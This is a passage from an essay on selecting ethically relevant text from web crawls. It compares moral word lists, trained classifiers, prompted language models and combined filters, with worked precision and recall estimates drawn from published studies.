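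The method lowers recall because the researchers treated "unsure" as no. They instructed the large model to answer "unsure" when a reference to a person was unclear, indirect or implicit. This is sensible for finding clear mentions of a group, but in a search for ethics it could remove many good passages, since people often leave a moral judgement implicit.

A curator could write similar definitions for an ethics list, such as "fair, meaning that someone treats people justly". This should remove passages about fair skies and county fairs. It would not separate the two passages on child poverty, because the words have the same sense in both. The curator could change the definition to require that the writer judge someone's conduct, but the model would then be classifying the whole passage instead of checking the meaning of a word.

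### Requiring companion words

A curator can also require a second, related word near an ambiguous one. For example, "fair" might need "treat", "pay" or "deserve" within 20 words. This removes most weather forecasts, but it also removes relevant sentences such as "It isn't fair that she has to go alone."

The Moralization Corpus, by Becker and colleagues, suggests that it could be useful to search for verbs such as "should" and "must" alongside moral words. Among passages on which at least 80 per cent of both people and models agreed, these verbs appeared in 71 per cent of the moralizations and 22 per cent of the neutral passages. Five or more moral words appeared in 90 per cent of the moralizations and 25 per cent of the neutral passages.

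In the whole training and development data, 18 per cent of passages were moralizations. If the figures for "should" and similar verbs held there, requiring such a verb would raise precision to about 41 per cent but lose 29 per cent of the moralizations. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the figures come from the clearest passages. The models also seem to rely on such words, so passages containing them were more likely to produce agreement.

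Companion words help identify the sense of a matched word. Krovetz and Croft, in *Lexical Ambiguity and Information Retrieval*, found that resolving ambiguity made little difference to search results for documents that shared many words with the query, probably because the words clarify one another. For example, "fair" probably doesn't describe the weather on a page that also contains "deserve" and "unjust". Sense disambiguation should therefore be most useful for short passages with a single match, which a rule requiring companion words also tends to miss.

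### Excluding phrases and limiting sites

Exclusion phrases work well for wording that hardly varies, such as "all rights reserved", "fairness opinion" and "harmful if swallowed". How much relevant text they remove depends on whether the program ignores only the phrase or rejects the whole page. For example, a newsletter page might contain a copyright notice and a letter about a care home that uses the words "deceived" and "deserves". The page can still qualify if the program ignores only "all rights reserved", but the letter is lost if the program rejects the whole page. Blocklists that remove whole documents can delete discussions of harm in the same way.

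Even when the program ignores only the phrase, it can lose a relevant passage that has no other match. For example, an article might argue that banks write fairness opinions to please the managers who pay them, but contain no other word from the list. The curator can estimate this loss by reading a sample of the passages that each phrase removes.

Limiting the number of passages from each site reduces the effect of repeated notices and keyword stuffing. If an online shop repeats the same sentence about consent on 20,000 pages, a limit of 100 removes 19,900 copies. But the same limit would remove 49,900 of 50,000 relevant posts from a forum about moral dilemmas. Removing duplicates first is safer, since it reduces the shop's notice to one copy and keeps the forum's posts. A limit is then needed mainly for sites that generate many slightly different versions of the same text, and the curator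 can set it higher.

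## Ethical passages that the lists miss

A curator who reads the selected passages will find false matches, such as county fairs and copyright notices, but not the ethical passages that the list missed. Some of the missed passages contain no moral vocabulary because the writer leaves the reader to judge. Others use moral words from a language, dialect, religion or generation that the list's makers didn't have in mind. Adding words to the list helps much more with unfamiliar vocabulary than with unstated judgements.

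### Judgements left to the reader

Psychologists who study how people classify wrongdoing use moral vignettes, short descriptions of someone behaving badly. Nguyen and colleagues tested their classifier on 115 of these, each describing a violation of one moral foundation. In a fairness vignette, a politician uses federal tax dollars to build an extension on his home. In one about loyalty, a head cheerleader boos her own school's team at a homecoming game.

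Neither vignette contains a word from the 25-word example list. "Politician", "tax" and "home" are such ordinary words that a list including them would select much of the news. Readers can see what the politician did wrong without the word "dishonest" because they know what taxes are for.

People who ask for advice often leave out moral words too. Here is an invented request:

> My brother lent me £2,000 when I lost my job. I'm working again and could pay him back, but he has never mentioned it and I think he's forgotten. My wife wants to spend it on a new boiler. He earns more than the two of us put together. Would you say anything?

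The list matches nothing in this request either. If the writer had ended with "Would it be dishonest to keep quiet?", the program would have selected the request, even though the dilemma would be the same.

Real requests can be just as hard to find. Nguyen and colleagues print a shortened post from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The writer had invited some atheist friends to a wedding party but not to the Catholic ceremony, to spare them the boredom, and one friend took offence. Nguyen and colleagues print three of the 868 judgements the post received. One, which their classifier labelled as being about fairness, suggests making the ceremony optional for everyone so that nobody feels excluded. Another tells the writer not to assume what people want, which is close to what a curator might mean by autonomy.

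No word from the 25-word list appears in the printed post or in any of the three replies. Two of the replies begin with "YTA", the forum's abbreviation for the verdict that the writer is in the wrong. A curator could add "YTA" to the list, but it would help on very few other sites.

Moral judgements can go unstated in many other kinds of writing. The 25-word list matches none of these invented passages.

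| Kind of text | Passage | Words that might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable | The fox promised the crow half the cheese, ate all of it and blamed the mice. | "promise", "blame" |
| Wrongdoing told without comment | The foreman knew the scaffold was loose and sent the new boy up. | none |
| Excuse | Everyone on the team added a bit to their expenses, so I'd have looked odd if I hadn't. | none |
| Euphemism | The regiment pacified the village. | "pacify" |
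| Everyday disapproval | You don't leave your mates to pay the bill. That's not on. | the phrase "not on" |

Adding the suggested words would also bring in false positives. "Promise" matches advertisements for phones that promise a longer battery life, and "not on" matches "not on Tuesdays". The passages about the foreman and the expenses are even harder to find with a word list, because neither contains a word that is much more common in moral writing than elsewhere.

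A curator who wants a model to recognise euphemisms needs examples like the sentence about the regiment, but a list of openly moral words is unlikely to find them. Not everyone would count that sentence as ethically relevant, since the writer chose "pacified" to avoid a judgement.

Researchers who label moral text by hand allow for judgements like these. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to record whether each comment expressed its moral sentiment explicitly or implicitly. They also used a category called "thin morality" for judgements that don't clearly refer to any moral foundation, which would probably include "That's not on".

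However, their collection of 16,123 comments can't show how much of the moral writing on Reddit is implicit. Moral comments were too rare for random sampling, even in forums chosen for their moral content, so the researchers scored every comment by how close its words were to a list of moral seed words and took half of their sample from the top 5 per cent. This favours explicit comments, so the share of implicit ones is probably lower in the corpus than on the forums.

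### Moral rules in plain words

People often use plain words even when they openly state a moral rule. *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022), a collection of moral rules of thumb for studying chatbots, gives ten example rules about care, fairness and liberty. The 25-word list misses seven of them. It matches the three that forbid abusing your kids, discriminating against people with disabilities and celebrating when someone is hurt.

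The list misses "It is bad to steal" and "Parents should not have a favorite child", along with rules about paying bills and telling people when someone needs medical attention. It has five words for autonomy but misses all three rules about liberty, which concern controlling a partner's body, stopping people from voting and letting people practise their religion.

Nine of the ten rules contain "should", "wrong" or "bad" (counting "shouldn't" as "should"), so adding these words to the list would raise the number of matches from three to nine. On a crawl, these words would also match "You should see a green light", "the wrong size" and "bad weather". Becker and colleagues found "should" and similar verbs in many neutral passages, so a curator would probably want to combine these words with some other sign of moral content.

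The 25-word list does better on openly political text. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) prints four English tweets as examples of moral language, and the list matches three of them through "hurt", "suffer" and "rights". It misses the fourth, a complaint that an allegation is now enough to ruin someone's life. These sets of examples are small and hand-picked, so they don't give a usable estimate of recall.

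Larger tests of the published dictionaries also gave poor results. Nguyen and colleagues scored the 29,000 rules in the test portion of Social Chemistry, a collection of 292,000 moral rules of thumb labelled with moral foundations. They report that word-count methods often did only slightly better than chance, while their own classifier, Mformer, had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.80, depending on the foundation. On the vignettes, Mformer's AUC reached 0.95 for authority, and logistic regression, a simple trained model, came second for every foundation except loyalty, ahead of the dictionaries.

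These results are limited evidence about misses, because almost every text in these collections is moral. They measure whether a dictionary can tell rules about care, for example, from rules about something else, which a curator who wants ethical text of any kind doesn't need it to do. For a list that only records whether a text matches, an AUC of 0.55 means that the share of care rules it matches is 10 percentage points higher than the share of other rules. The dictionary might match 15 per cent of the care rules and 5 per cent of the others, and so miss most of the moral rules. But the AUC would be the same if it matched 80 and 70 per cent, finding most of the moral rules but putting many in the wrong category. Low shares are quite plausible because the rules are only a sentence long, but the AUC can't show whether they are low.

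Labelling errors make the scores somewhat worse than they should be. In *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, for example, the rule "It's wrong to fight in an unjust war" does not have the fairness label. If a dictionary lists "unjust" under fairness, its match on this rule would count as a false positive.

### What people care about and the words they use

If moral concerns show up mainly in moral words, a long enough list should find most of the people who hold them. Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language*. They collected 107,798 Facebook posts from 2,691 English speakers (about 40 each), who also filled in a questionnaire about how much they cared about each moral foundation. They then measured how well people's posts predicted their answers, using both a moral dictionary and methods that draw on all the language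 in the posts.

In a summary of the study, Trager and colleagues report that people who used more of the dictionary's words for care, fairness or purity tended to care more about the same foundation, but that words for authority and loyalty showed no such link. *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2020), an earlier poster on a nearly identical group, found a positive link between virtue words and concern only for care and purity. People who cared more about authority used fewer vice words.

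Zangari and colleagues report in their survey that methods using more of people's language generally made better predictions than the moral dictionary, so some words that reveal a person's moral concerns are missing from it. Kennedy and colleagues argue that looking for morality only in explicitly moral words is artificial, because people also take part in moral debates through a wide range of ordinary social language.

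Even the better methods left most of the differences between people unexplained. Fairness was the hardest concern to predict and purity the easiest. According to a library catalogue's version of the abstract for *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* (2021), language explained 4 per cent of the variation in concern with fairness and 21 per cent in concern with purity. These figures are not in the published abstract, so they may come from an earlier draft.

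The study is about people, though, whereas a curator selects passages. Someone who cares deeply about fairness may post mostly about football, and predicting their questionnaire answers would not identify the few posts in which they discuss fairness. The results still suggest that a word list would underrepresent some people who care about ethics but rarely use its vocabulary. The finding on fairness may also be specific to English speakers on Facebook. *Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use*, a study of Japanese Twitter users, reports that concern with fairness did predict how people wrote about moral issues.

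### Translating a list

More than half of the documents in Common Crawl are mainly in languages other than English, and an English list will miss nearly all the moral discussion in them. The easiest remedy is to translate the list by machine, but a word on a list has no context to show which meaning the curator intended. A program could translate "fair" into French as "foire", meaning a trade fair or funfair.

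A common check is back-translation, in which the program translates each result back into English and someone compares it with the original word. This catches many mistakes, but "foire" translates back to "fair" and passes. A French speaker who knows what the list is for would notice the problem, so it helps to have people check the entries, as Becker and colleagues did for the French and Italian versions of their dictionary.

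Some entries work poorly in another language even when they are translated correctly. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used translation and back-translation to put the eMFD into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The eMFD includes "swamp", probably because of Donald Trump's slogan "drain the swamp", but Hindi speakers are unlikely to use their word for a swamp to accuse politicians of corruption.

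Farid and colleagues used the translated dictionaries to measure moral vocabulary in a language model's explanations of its answers to moral questions. The scores were high and steady in English and Chinese but consistently lower in Hindi. The researchers treat this as a difference in how the model reasons in each language, but the scores could also be lower because the translated dictionary fits Hindi less well. When a second model rated the same explanations for the ethical theories they drew on, duty-based ethics was the most prominent in Hindi, so the Hindi explanations evidently contained plenty of ethical content.

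To test whether the dictionary causes the lower Hindi scores, researchers could have people translate a set of English passages into Hindi, then score both versions. If the Hindi versions still scored lower, the dictionary would be the likely cause.

A translated word list also needs matching rules that suit the new language. German joins words together, so a search for "Gerechtigkeit" (justice) as a whole word misses "Steuergerechtigkeit" (tax justice). Arabic attaches "and" and "the" to the front of words. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so the program first has to decide where each word begins and ends.

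The most basic limit of translated word lists is that translators start from the English list. They can correct its entries but have no reason to think of moral terms with no English equivalent. Native speakers can supply such terms if asked to write or suggest entries, though this is slower.

Some languages have their own moral dictionaries. *Development and validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary* describes one, which Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2021) used with the English MFD to compare tweets in *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media*. They found relatively more language about fairness, loyalty and purity in the Japanese tweets. This could reflect a difference between the two groups of Twitter users, or the Japanese dictionary may cover those subjects better. The Japanese dictionary also uses the same five foundations as the English ones, so it could miss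 moral ideas that don't fit them.

For *MFTCXplain*, Trager and colleagues used native speakers instead of dictionaries. The speakers read 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese, labelled the moral foundations and marked the words that had guided them. Tweets labelled as being about authority contained 15 per cent of the words in the Persian part of the collection, compared with 8 per cent in English, 2 per cent in Portuguese and 1 per cent in Italian.

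These differences probably have a lot to do with topics. Most of the Portuguese tweets, for example, date from the resignation of a Brazilian justice minister. Even so, the differences show why a list that balances themes sensibly in English may balance them poorly in another language.

### Dialects, religions and slang

English text can also express a clear moral judgement without using any of the list's 25 words. British speakers may say that someone is "bang out of order", a Scots speaker may call a sly person "sleekit", and some English speakers say that a friend "did them dirty". A blocklist may also have removed some dialect writing before a curator applies the word list.

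Religious writers often discuss the list's themes in their own terms. Someone on a Muslim forum might ask whether a kind of loan is "haram" (forbidden). A rabbi might warn against "lashon hara", which means saying damaging things about others, even if they are true. "Ahimsa", the principle of not harming living things, is important in Hindu, Buddhist and Jain ethics. A page about any of these may well also contain "harm" or "hurt", but a short question or comment often won't.

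A curator can add such terms, but needs to check for other meanings and spellings. "Haram" also matches news about the armed group Boko Haram, and some writers spell it "haraam". "Karma" is also the name of Reddit's points system. "Ubuntu", a southern African idea that people are people through other people, is also a popular operating system, so most matches in a web crawl would probably be about software.

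Word lists need regular updates to catch new slang. "Gaslight", meaning to make someone doubt their own memory or judgement, is now a common accusation of deception, but a list from 2009 would be unlikely to include it. Adding new slang each year makes it harder to compare crawls, since an apparent rise in moral language could come from the additions. A curator can keep the old list for comparisons and use an updated one to select text.

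A different moral theory can also suggest missing words. The eMACD is a dictionary based on morality as cooperation, a theory that treats bravery as a moral virtue in its own right. Its annotators could therefore highlight praise for bravery, which has no obvious place among the five moral foundations used for the eMFD. For dialect and religious terms, however, the best source is probably people who use them.

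### Two ideas of fairness

Kraft and Klemmensen (2023), in *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric*, found that political opponents in the United States and Britain often use the same moral words with different meanings in their speeches. They quote Haidt's observation that fairness often implies equality on the left but proportionality on the right, meaning that people should get what they have earned.

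Kraft and Klemmensen used MFD 2.0 to find moral sentences in speeches, including those by British party leaders and State of the Union addresses. They turned each sentence into a vector by combining the vectors of its words, leaving out the moral word itself so that the result reflected what a politician was talking about when using a word such as "fair". These contexts differed most between the two sides for loyalty in the United States and for fairness in Britain. The differences also seemed larger when politicians addressed their own supporters than when addressing the whole country.

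A curator who searches for "fair" should therefore find speeches by both sides. But the study included only sentences with a word from MFD 2.0, so it couldn't detect moral language that uses none of the dictionary's words. One side might make more of its arguments in such language than the other.

The 25-word list may miss arguments about proportionality. The Reddit comment in the test data that Mformer scored highest for fairness complains that the government taxes the same money when someone earns it, gives it away and spends it. The comment contains none of the listed words. Under fairness, the list has "equal", "impartial" and "discriminate", which suit arguments about equal treatment. Its only word for arguments about what people have earned is "deserve", which appears under justice.

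Trager and colleagues labelled their Reddit comments with separate categories for equality and proportionality instead of a single fairness category, following a recent revision of moral foundations theory. A curator could split fairness in the same way and make sure that each half has enough words. "Merit", "handout" and "scrounger" would help find passages about proportionality. "Earn" would too, but it would also select many pages about loyalty points and interest rates.

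### Do long pages solve the problem?

A defender of word lists could reply that most long pages contain a listed word somewhere, so the lists mainly miss short texts and stories. The wedding post supports this. Its printed extracts contain no listed word, but the page has 868 judgements, and at least one almost certainly includes "fair" or "hurt". A program that keeps any page with a match would very probably keep the whole discussion.

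How often this happens depends on the page's length and how often the writer uses listed words. The table uses the same formula as before, with invented rates.

| Text | Words | Listed words per 1,000 | Chance of at least one match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short comment | 100 | 2 | 18% |
| Short article | 300 | 2 | 45% |
| Long article | 1,000 | 2 | 86% |
| Short story | 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Longer story | 3,000 | 0.5 | 78% |

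Short pages are too common for a curator to ignore. Nearly half of the pages that Visokay and colleagues measured in 2026 had fewer than 300 words. Short pages include many of the comments, complaints and requests for advice in which people discuss right and wrong in everyday terms.

Word lists can find long ethical pages, but the matching word may have nothing to do with a page's ethical content. A program might select a story about a betrayed friendship because the heroine has "fair" hair, and a hairdressing guide of the same length could be selected for the same reason. If the program finds long ethical pages only because it selects nearly all long pages, the curator still has to separate the ethical pages from the rest.

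Curators can select fewer long pages by requiring either a minimum rate of matches or words from two themes close together. But these rules reject many of the stories that the any-match rule keeps. The story in the table, for example, has only one listed word in every 2,000.

Selecting passages instead of whole pages also reintroduces the misses. Suppose someone answers the man who owes his brother £2,000 with "He deserves to know." The program keeps the answer because of "deserves" but drops the question, so the corpus gains a moral verdict without the situation it refers to. Keeping the text around each match would fix this case but also add more irrelevant text around false positives.

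### What a longer list can recover

Adding words can recover any passage that contains a distinctive moral word the list lacks, such as "steal", "haram" or "scrounger". A curator can find these words by reading a sample of missed passages or by asking speakers of other dialects and languages. A curator could also add context-dependent words such as "guise", which Becker and colleagues say other moral dictionaries leave out.

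Each round of new words will probably help less than the last, because people tend to add the most common missing words first. In *From Stance to Concern*, even the lexicon with 5,623 added terms missed about a third of the moral labels on the election tweets.

No list of single words can recover a passage whose moral meaning depends on how ordinary words fit together. These two invented sentences contain exactly the same words:

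> On the hottest day of the year, he left the dog in the car and took the shopping indoors.

> On the hottest day of the year, he left the shopping in the car and took the dog indoors.

Only the first passage describes someone doing wrong, but any word list that selects it will also select the second. A curator could add the phrase "dog in the car", but it would match many accounts of harmless trips to the beach and would miss a similar wrong involving a spaniel in a van.

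## Classifiers, language models and combined filters

A language model uses the order of words, so it can distinguish a man who left his dog in a hot car from a man who left his shopping there. Most alternatives to word lists therefore rely on a language model of some size. These alternatives can find implicit judgements, but they need more computation, and the curator can no longer identify the word that caused a text to be selected.

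### Comparing passages with seed words

The simplest alternative is embedding similarity. The curator picks a few seed words for a theme, such as "fair", "unjust" and "deserve", and a program selects the passages whose average word vector is close enough to the average vector of the seeds. This method needs no labelled examples, and it can find a passage about a swindle that contains none of the seed words. However, it did worse than the dictionaries on most moral foundations when Nguyen and colleagues tested it.

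The averaging probably causes most of the errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every moral word has the vector (1, 0) and every ordinary word has the vector (0, 1). A passage of 20 words with one moral word averages (0.05, 0.95), and its similarity to the seeds is only 0.05. With five moral words out of 20, the similarity rises to 0.32. A short complaint that something isn't fair therefore scores little higher than a recipe. Averages also ignore word order, so the dog and shopping examples get the same score.

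Language models can produce a vector for a whole passage that reflects word order. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which such vectors arranged moral judgements roughly as people do, and a simple linear classifier could detect moral foundations from a model's internal activity. The vectors therefore contain useful information about morality, but a curator usually needs labelled examples to extract it.

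### Training a classifier on labelled text

To build a classifier, people label thousands of passages as ethically relevant or not. A program then adjusts a small language model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible, and the curator selects passages that score above a chosen threshold. Mformer is a classifier of this kind, and it ranked moral text much better than any dictionary.

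A classifier can lose accuracy on text that differs from its training data. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) trained one classifier on tweets and another on Reddit comments to detect whether a text expressed any moral foundation, then tested both on each source. On tweets, the AUC was 0.94 for the classifier trained on tweets and 0.86 for the one trained on Reddit. On Reddit comments, it was 0.86 for the Reddit classifier and 0.80 for the Twitter one. The drop was larger for single foundations, such as loyalty in tweets, where the AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.71.

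Tweets and Reddit comments are fairly similar, since both are short and these collections are largely about politics and personal disputes. A crawl also contains sermons, instruction manuals and online shops, so the loss there could be larger. A curator can reduce this loss by labelling pages from the crawl.

Labels from the right source can still be inconsistent. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, report how often annotators agreed in three collections labelled for moral foundations. They use a version of kappa that assumes chance agreement of one half. For yes-or-no labels, this means

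adjusted kappa = 2 × observed agreement − 1

Annotators agreed least on whether a text had any moral content, which is the question closest to a curator's. Adjusted kappa for this question was 0.34 for tweets and 0.38 for Reddit comments, so two annotators agreed on only about 67 to 69 per cent of texts. Kappa was higher for each single foundation (0.52 to 0.83), partly because most texts lack any given foundation and both annotators say no.

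A classifier can't resolve such disagreements, because it learns whatever rule was used to combine several people's answers into one label. If one yes is enough to label a text moral, the classifier learns to select more texts than if the label requires a majority. If each passage has only one annotator, it learns a mixture of different people's standards.

### Asking a large language model

A large language model can answer a question about a passage without further training. The curator writes a prompt describing what to look for, sends it with each passage and records the answers. This method requires few labels, but the curator still needs some to check the results.

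In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested prompts of this kind on 13 labelled datasets, from tweets to descriptions of traditional societies. Their best prompt asks for a 1 or 0 for each of the five moral foundations in a single request, whereas earlier researchers had asked about one foundation at a time. On Reddit comments, the combined prompt raised the F-score for authority from 0.21 to 0.43 and for sanctity from 0.14 to 0.38. Moral foundations often occur together, so answering for one can help the model answer for the next. Asking the model to explain its reasoning first made the results significantly worse.

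The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. Mformer, which some of the same researchers had built, did better than GPT-4o-mini on the kinds of text Mformer was trained on. The prompted GPT-4o-mini did better for every foundation on moral rules of thumb and vignettes, which were new to Mformer. Mformer was slightly ahead for loyalty and sanctity on a set of 320 arguments.

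Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on labelled examples. Training on 50 or 300 examples often made it worse on new kinds of text. Even against training on 30,000 examples, the original model with the same prompt had the best result in 12 of 20 comparisons. A curator who can get only a few hundred labels should probably use them to test a prompt.

The tests don't show how well the prompt would find ethical text in a crawl. The prompt describes its input as "a piece of morality-related text", but most web pages aren't, and the curator is trying to find out which ones are. Rewording the prompt changed the AUC by no more than 0.01 on the test collections, but a crawl contains far more irrelevant text.

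### Adding dictionary words to a language model

If dictionaries and language models make different mistakes, combining them might help. Chen and colleagues tried three ways:

- They added the 88 words that the first MFD, MFD 2.0 and the eMFD share to the prompt.
- They revised those 88 words by comparing MFD 2.0 with the language model. A word gained a point for each sentence containing it that only the dictionary classified correctly, and lost one for each that only the model did. This produced a list of 99 words, also for the prompt.
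- They trained a logistic regression on the words in MFD 2.0 and averaged its probability with the language model's, choosing the weights that gave the best AUC.

None of these was significantly better than the plain prompt. Across 15 tests (five foundations in each of three collections), the revised list improved the AUC in seven, the shared words in five and the averaging in four.

In the third method, the regression learned the word weights from labelled text, without using the language model. The weights correct some of the dictionary's odd choices. For example, "father", "wife" and "pandemic" received slightly negative weights for the foundations MFD 2.0 assigns them to. "Racist" and "justice" received the highest weights for fairness. But "steal" had a strongly positive weight for fairness and "stealing" a negative one, so some of the weights probably reflect chance patterns in the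 training texts.

### Are language models better than human annotators?

Before calculating a language model's error rate, researchers have to decide which answers are correct, which is difficult when annotators disagree. *Beyond Human Judgment* uses a Bayesian method that estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives more weight to the reliable ones.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 per cent of texts are about care. Two annotators say that a certain text isn't. Each of them misses half of the texts about care and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the others. A third annotator, who misses 20 per cent and wrongly accepts 15 per cent, says that it is. For each possibility, the method multiplies its base rate by the chance of getting these three answers:

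about care: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.040

not about care: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.097

The probability that the text is about care is therefore 0.040 / (0.040 + 0.097), or 29 per cent. A majority vote would have returned only a no, and a rule that accepts a single yes would have returned only a yes. In practice, nobody knows the annotators' error rates in advance, so the program estimates them together with the labels.

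Skorski and Landowska applied this method to more than 250,000 annotations of over 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages. They treated each of three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) as one more annotator. On average, the models missed 19.4 per cent of the cases where a text expressed a foundation, while the human annotators missed 52.7 per cent. The models wrongly reported a foundation in 16.1 per cent of the other cases, compared with 10.1 per cent for the human annotators. The researchers conclude that the models usually rank among the best quarter of annotators.

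In *The Moral Gap*, the same two researchers had concluded nearly the opposite, that language models systematically miss moral content. That study counted a text as positive if even one annotator had marked it. The table shows the share of positive Reddit comments that Claude Sonnet 4 missed in each study.

| Foundation | One annotator is enough | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 57% | 17% |
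| Care | 32% | 5% |
| Fairness | 49% | 12% |
| Loyalty | 54% | 9% |
| Sanctity | 70% | 8% |

Differences between the prompts may explain some of the gap, but the main cause is probably the rule for deciding each comment's correct label. Each comment had between three and four annotations on average. If a single yes is enough to label a comment positive, the model can be counted as missing a comment that most annotators also rejected.

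The Bayesian figures may overstate the models' performance, because a model's own answers help determine which answers count as correct. This matters most for the news passages, which had only about 1.3 human annotations each. The models did no better than people at judging whether a Reddit comment had any moral content. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on texts with and without moral content, was 62 to 74 per cent, compared with a human average of 75 per cent.

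Changing the prompt also changes the errors. When Skórski and Landowska used a more elaborate prompt on Reddit comments, the share of moral comments that Claude Sonnet 4 missed fell from 18 to 7 per cent, but the share of non-moral comments that it wrongly labelled as moral rose from 37 to 63 per cent.

A low base rate affects language models as much as word lists. If a model made errors at the average rates from *Beyond Human Judgment* on the million passages in the worked example, it would find 40,300 of the 50,000 relevant passages but accept about 153,000 irrelevant ones. Its precision would be 21 per cent, slightly below the word list's 24, and its recall would be 81 per cent, compared with the word list's 60. The real precision would probably be higher, because recipes and timetables are easier to reject than political tweets. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier,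 so newer ones may do better.

Commercial services can refuse to process some passages. In additional experiments by Skorski and Landowska, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service rejected about 10 per cent of the Twitter data for abusive or sexual language. For the models in the main study, moderation affected less than 1 per cent of the data. A curator should record refusals separately from negative answers, because people often use abusive language when they argue about right and wrong.

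Cost is usually the biggest obstacle to running a language model on a whole crawl. In May 2025, GPT-4o-mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens. At that price, processing the 15 trillion tokens of the web corpus FineWeb would cost about $2.25 million, not counting the prompts and answers.

### Training a small model on a large model's labels

It takes less compute to have a large model label a sample and train a small classifier to imitate it. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe using this method to select educational pages. They had already filtered 96 Common Crawl releases to make FineWeb, and wanted a smaller, educational corpus, FineWeb-Edu.

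They asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large open model from Meta, to score 460,000 random pages from one release on a scale of 0 to 5. They prompted it to focus on school-level knowledge, because it might otherwise favour highly technical pages. They then turned each page into a vector with an existing embedding model and trained a linear regression to predict the score from the vector, using 410,000 pages for training and 50,000 for testing.

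The filter kept pages with a rounded score of at least 3. At this threshold, the small classifier had an F-score of 82 out of 100 on the test pages. Processing all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, and the filter kept 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 per cent.

The F-score measures how closely the small classifier matched Llama's scores, because the researchers treated those scores as correct. If Llama underrates some kind of page, the classifier can copy the mistake and still get a high F-score. The filtered corpus, FineWeb-Edu, has a larger share of history, culture and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share of business, law, entertainment and travel. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on knowledge tests than models trained on FineWeb. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, rose from 33 to 37 per cent.

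A curator could replace the question about educational value with one about ethics. The prompt would need to say whether to count neutral reports and stories without a stated moral as relevant. Otherwise, the large model might mostly give high scores to essays that sound like philosophy. The sample would also need to be large, because if 1 per cent of pages are relevant, 460,000 random pages include only about 4,600 relevant ones.

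The large model could also recognize a narrower range of moral values than people do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares the advice that models and people give on real dilemmas, and reports that models rely on a narrower set of values. The paper studies advice, so it doesn't prove that models overlook other values when they label text. A curator can check for this by asking people from different backgrounds to label some of the same pages.

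### A word list followed by a classifier

Even a small classifier is slower than string matching, so a combined filter starts with a broad word list and runs the classifier only on the passages the list flags.

In the million-passage example, the list flags 125,000 passages, of which 30,000 are relevant. If the classifier keeps 90 per cent of the relevant passages and 5 per cent of the others, 27,000 relevant passages and 4,750 false positives remain, and precision rises from 24 to 85 per cent. The table also shows the result of running the same classifier on all one million passages.

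| Filter | Passages kept | Relevant passages kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list alone | 125,000 | 30,000 | 24% | 60% |
| Classifier alone | 92,500 | 45,000 | 49% | 90% |
| List, then classifier | 31,750 | 27,000 | 85% | 54% |

The combined filter has the highest precision, and its classifier processes only an eighth of the passages. But its recall is 54 per cent, the product of the list's recall (0.6) and the classifier's (0.9). A perfect classifier would raise it only to 60 per cent, because the classifier never receives the passages that the list misses, such as the one about the man who owes his brother £2,000.

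The gain in precision may be smaller in practice. Passages that the word list wrongly flags are harder for a classifier to reject than random text, because they contain moral words. For example, a classifier is more likely to wrongly accept a neutral report on child poverty than a timetable. The curator should therefore measure the classifier's error rate on flagged passages.

The curator can also run the classifier on a random sample of unflagged passages to find out what the list misses. Suppose the sample contains 50,000 of the 875,000 unflagged passages. About 1,140 of the sampled passages are relevant. The classifier accepts 90 per cent of these (about 1,030) and 5 per cent of the rest (about 2,440). If someone reads 500 of the roughly 3,470 accepted passages, about 148 will be relevant.

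Scaling this up gives an estimate of 18,000 relevant passages that the list missed but the classifier would have accepted, with a margin of error of roughly 3,000. The combined filter kept 27,000, so the word list excluded about 40 per cent of what the classifier could have found. Reading 500 unflagged passages without a classifier gave a much less precise estimate of 10,800 to 34,100 misses.

This estimate leaves out relevant passages that the classifier also rejects. There may be many if the classifier's training examples all came from flagged text, since it could have learned to depend on the same words as the list. People reading a smaller random sample would find some of them. The curator can then add these passages to the training data and use their vocabulary to extend the list.

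### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used a combined filter to remove text containing knowledge related to biological threats from a large training corpus, so their word list was a blocklist. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject and then checked each term. After a further test for terms common in general biology, 6,178 remained.

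The filter flagged any document with at least two of these terms. That was 8.42 per cent of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage, which included more scientific text. In one version of the filter, a classifier then checked the flagged documents from the final stage. It removed slightly over half of them, or 4.96 per cent of all final-stage documents, and returned the rest to the corpus. Even with the classifier checking both stages, filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

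A large language model rated only about 11 per cent of roughly 75,000 flagged web pages as relevant. The classifier removed a much larger share of the flagged final-stage documents, partly because these included many scientific papers and partly because the researchers deliberately set its threshold to remove too much rather than too little.

The list's measured recall was 98 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in the worked example. The test didn't measure how many relevant web pages the list missed, because it used only papers from the collection that had supplied the terms, rewritten versions of those papers, and web pages the list had already flagged. Technical subjects do suit word lists better than ethics does, though, since it's hard to discuss a particular virus without naming it.

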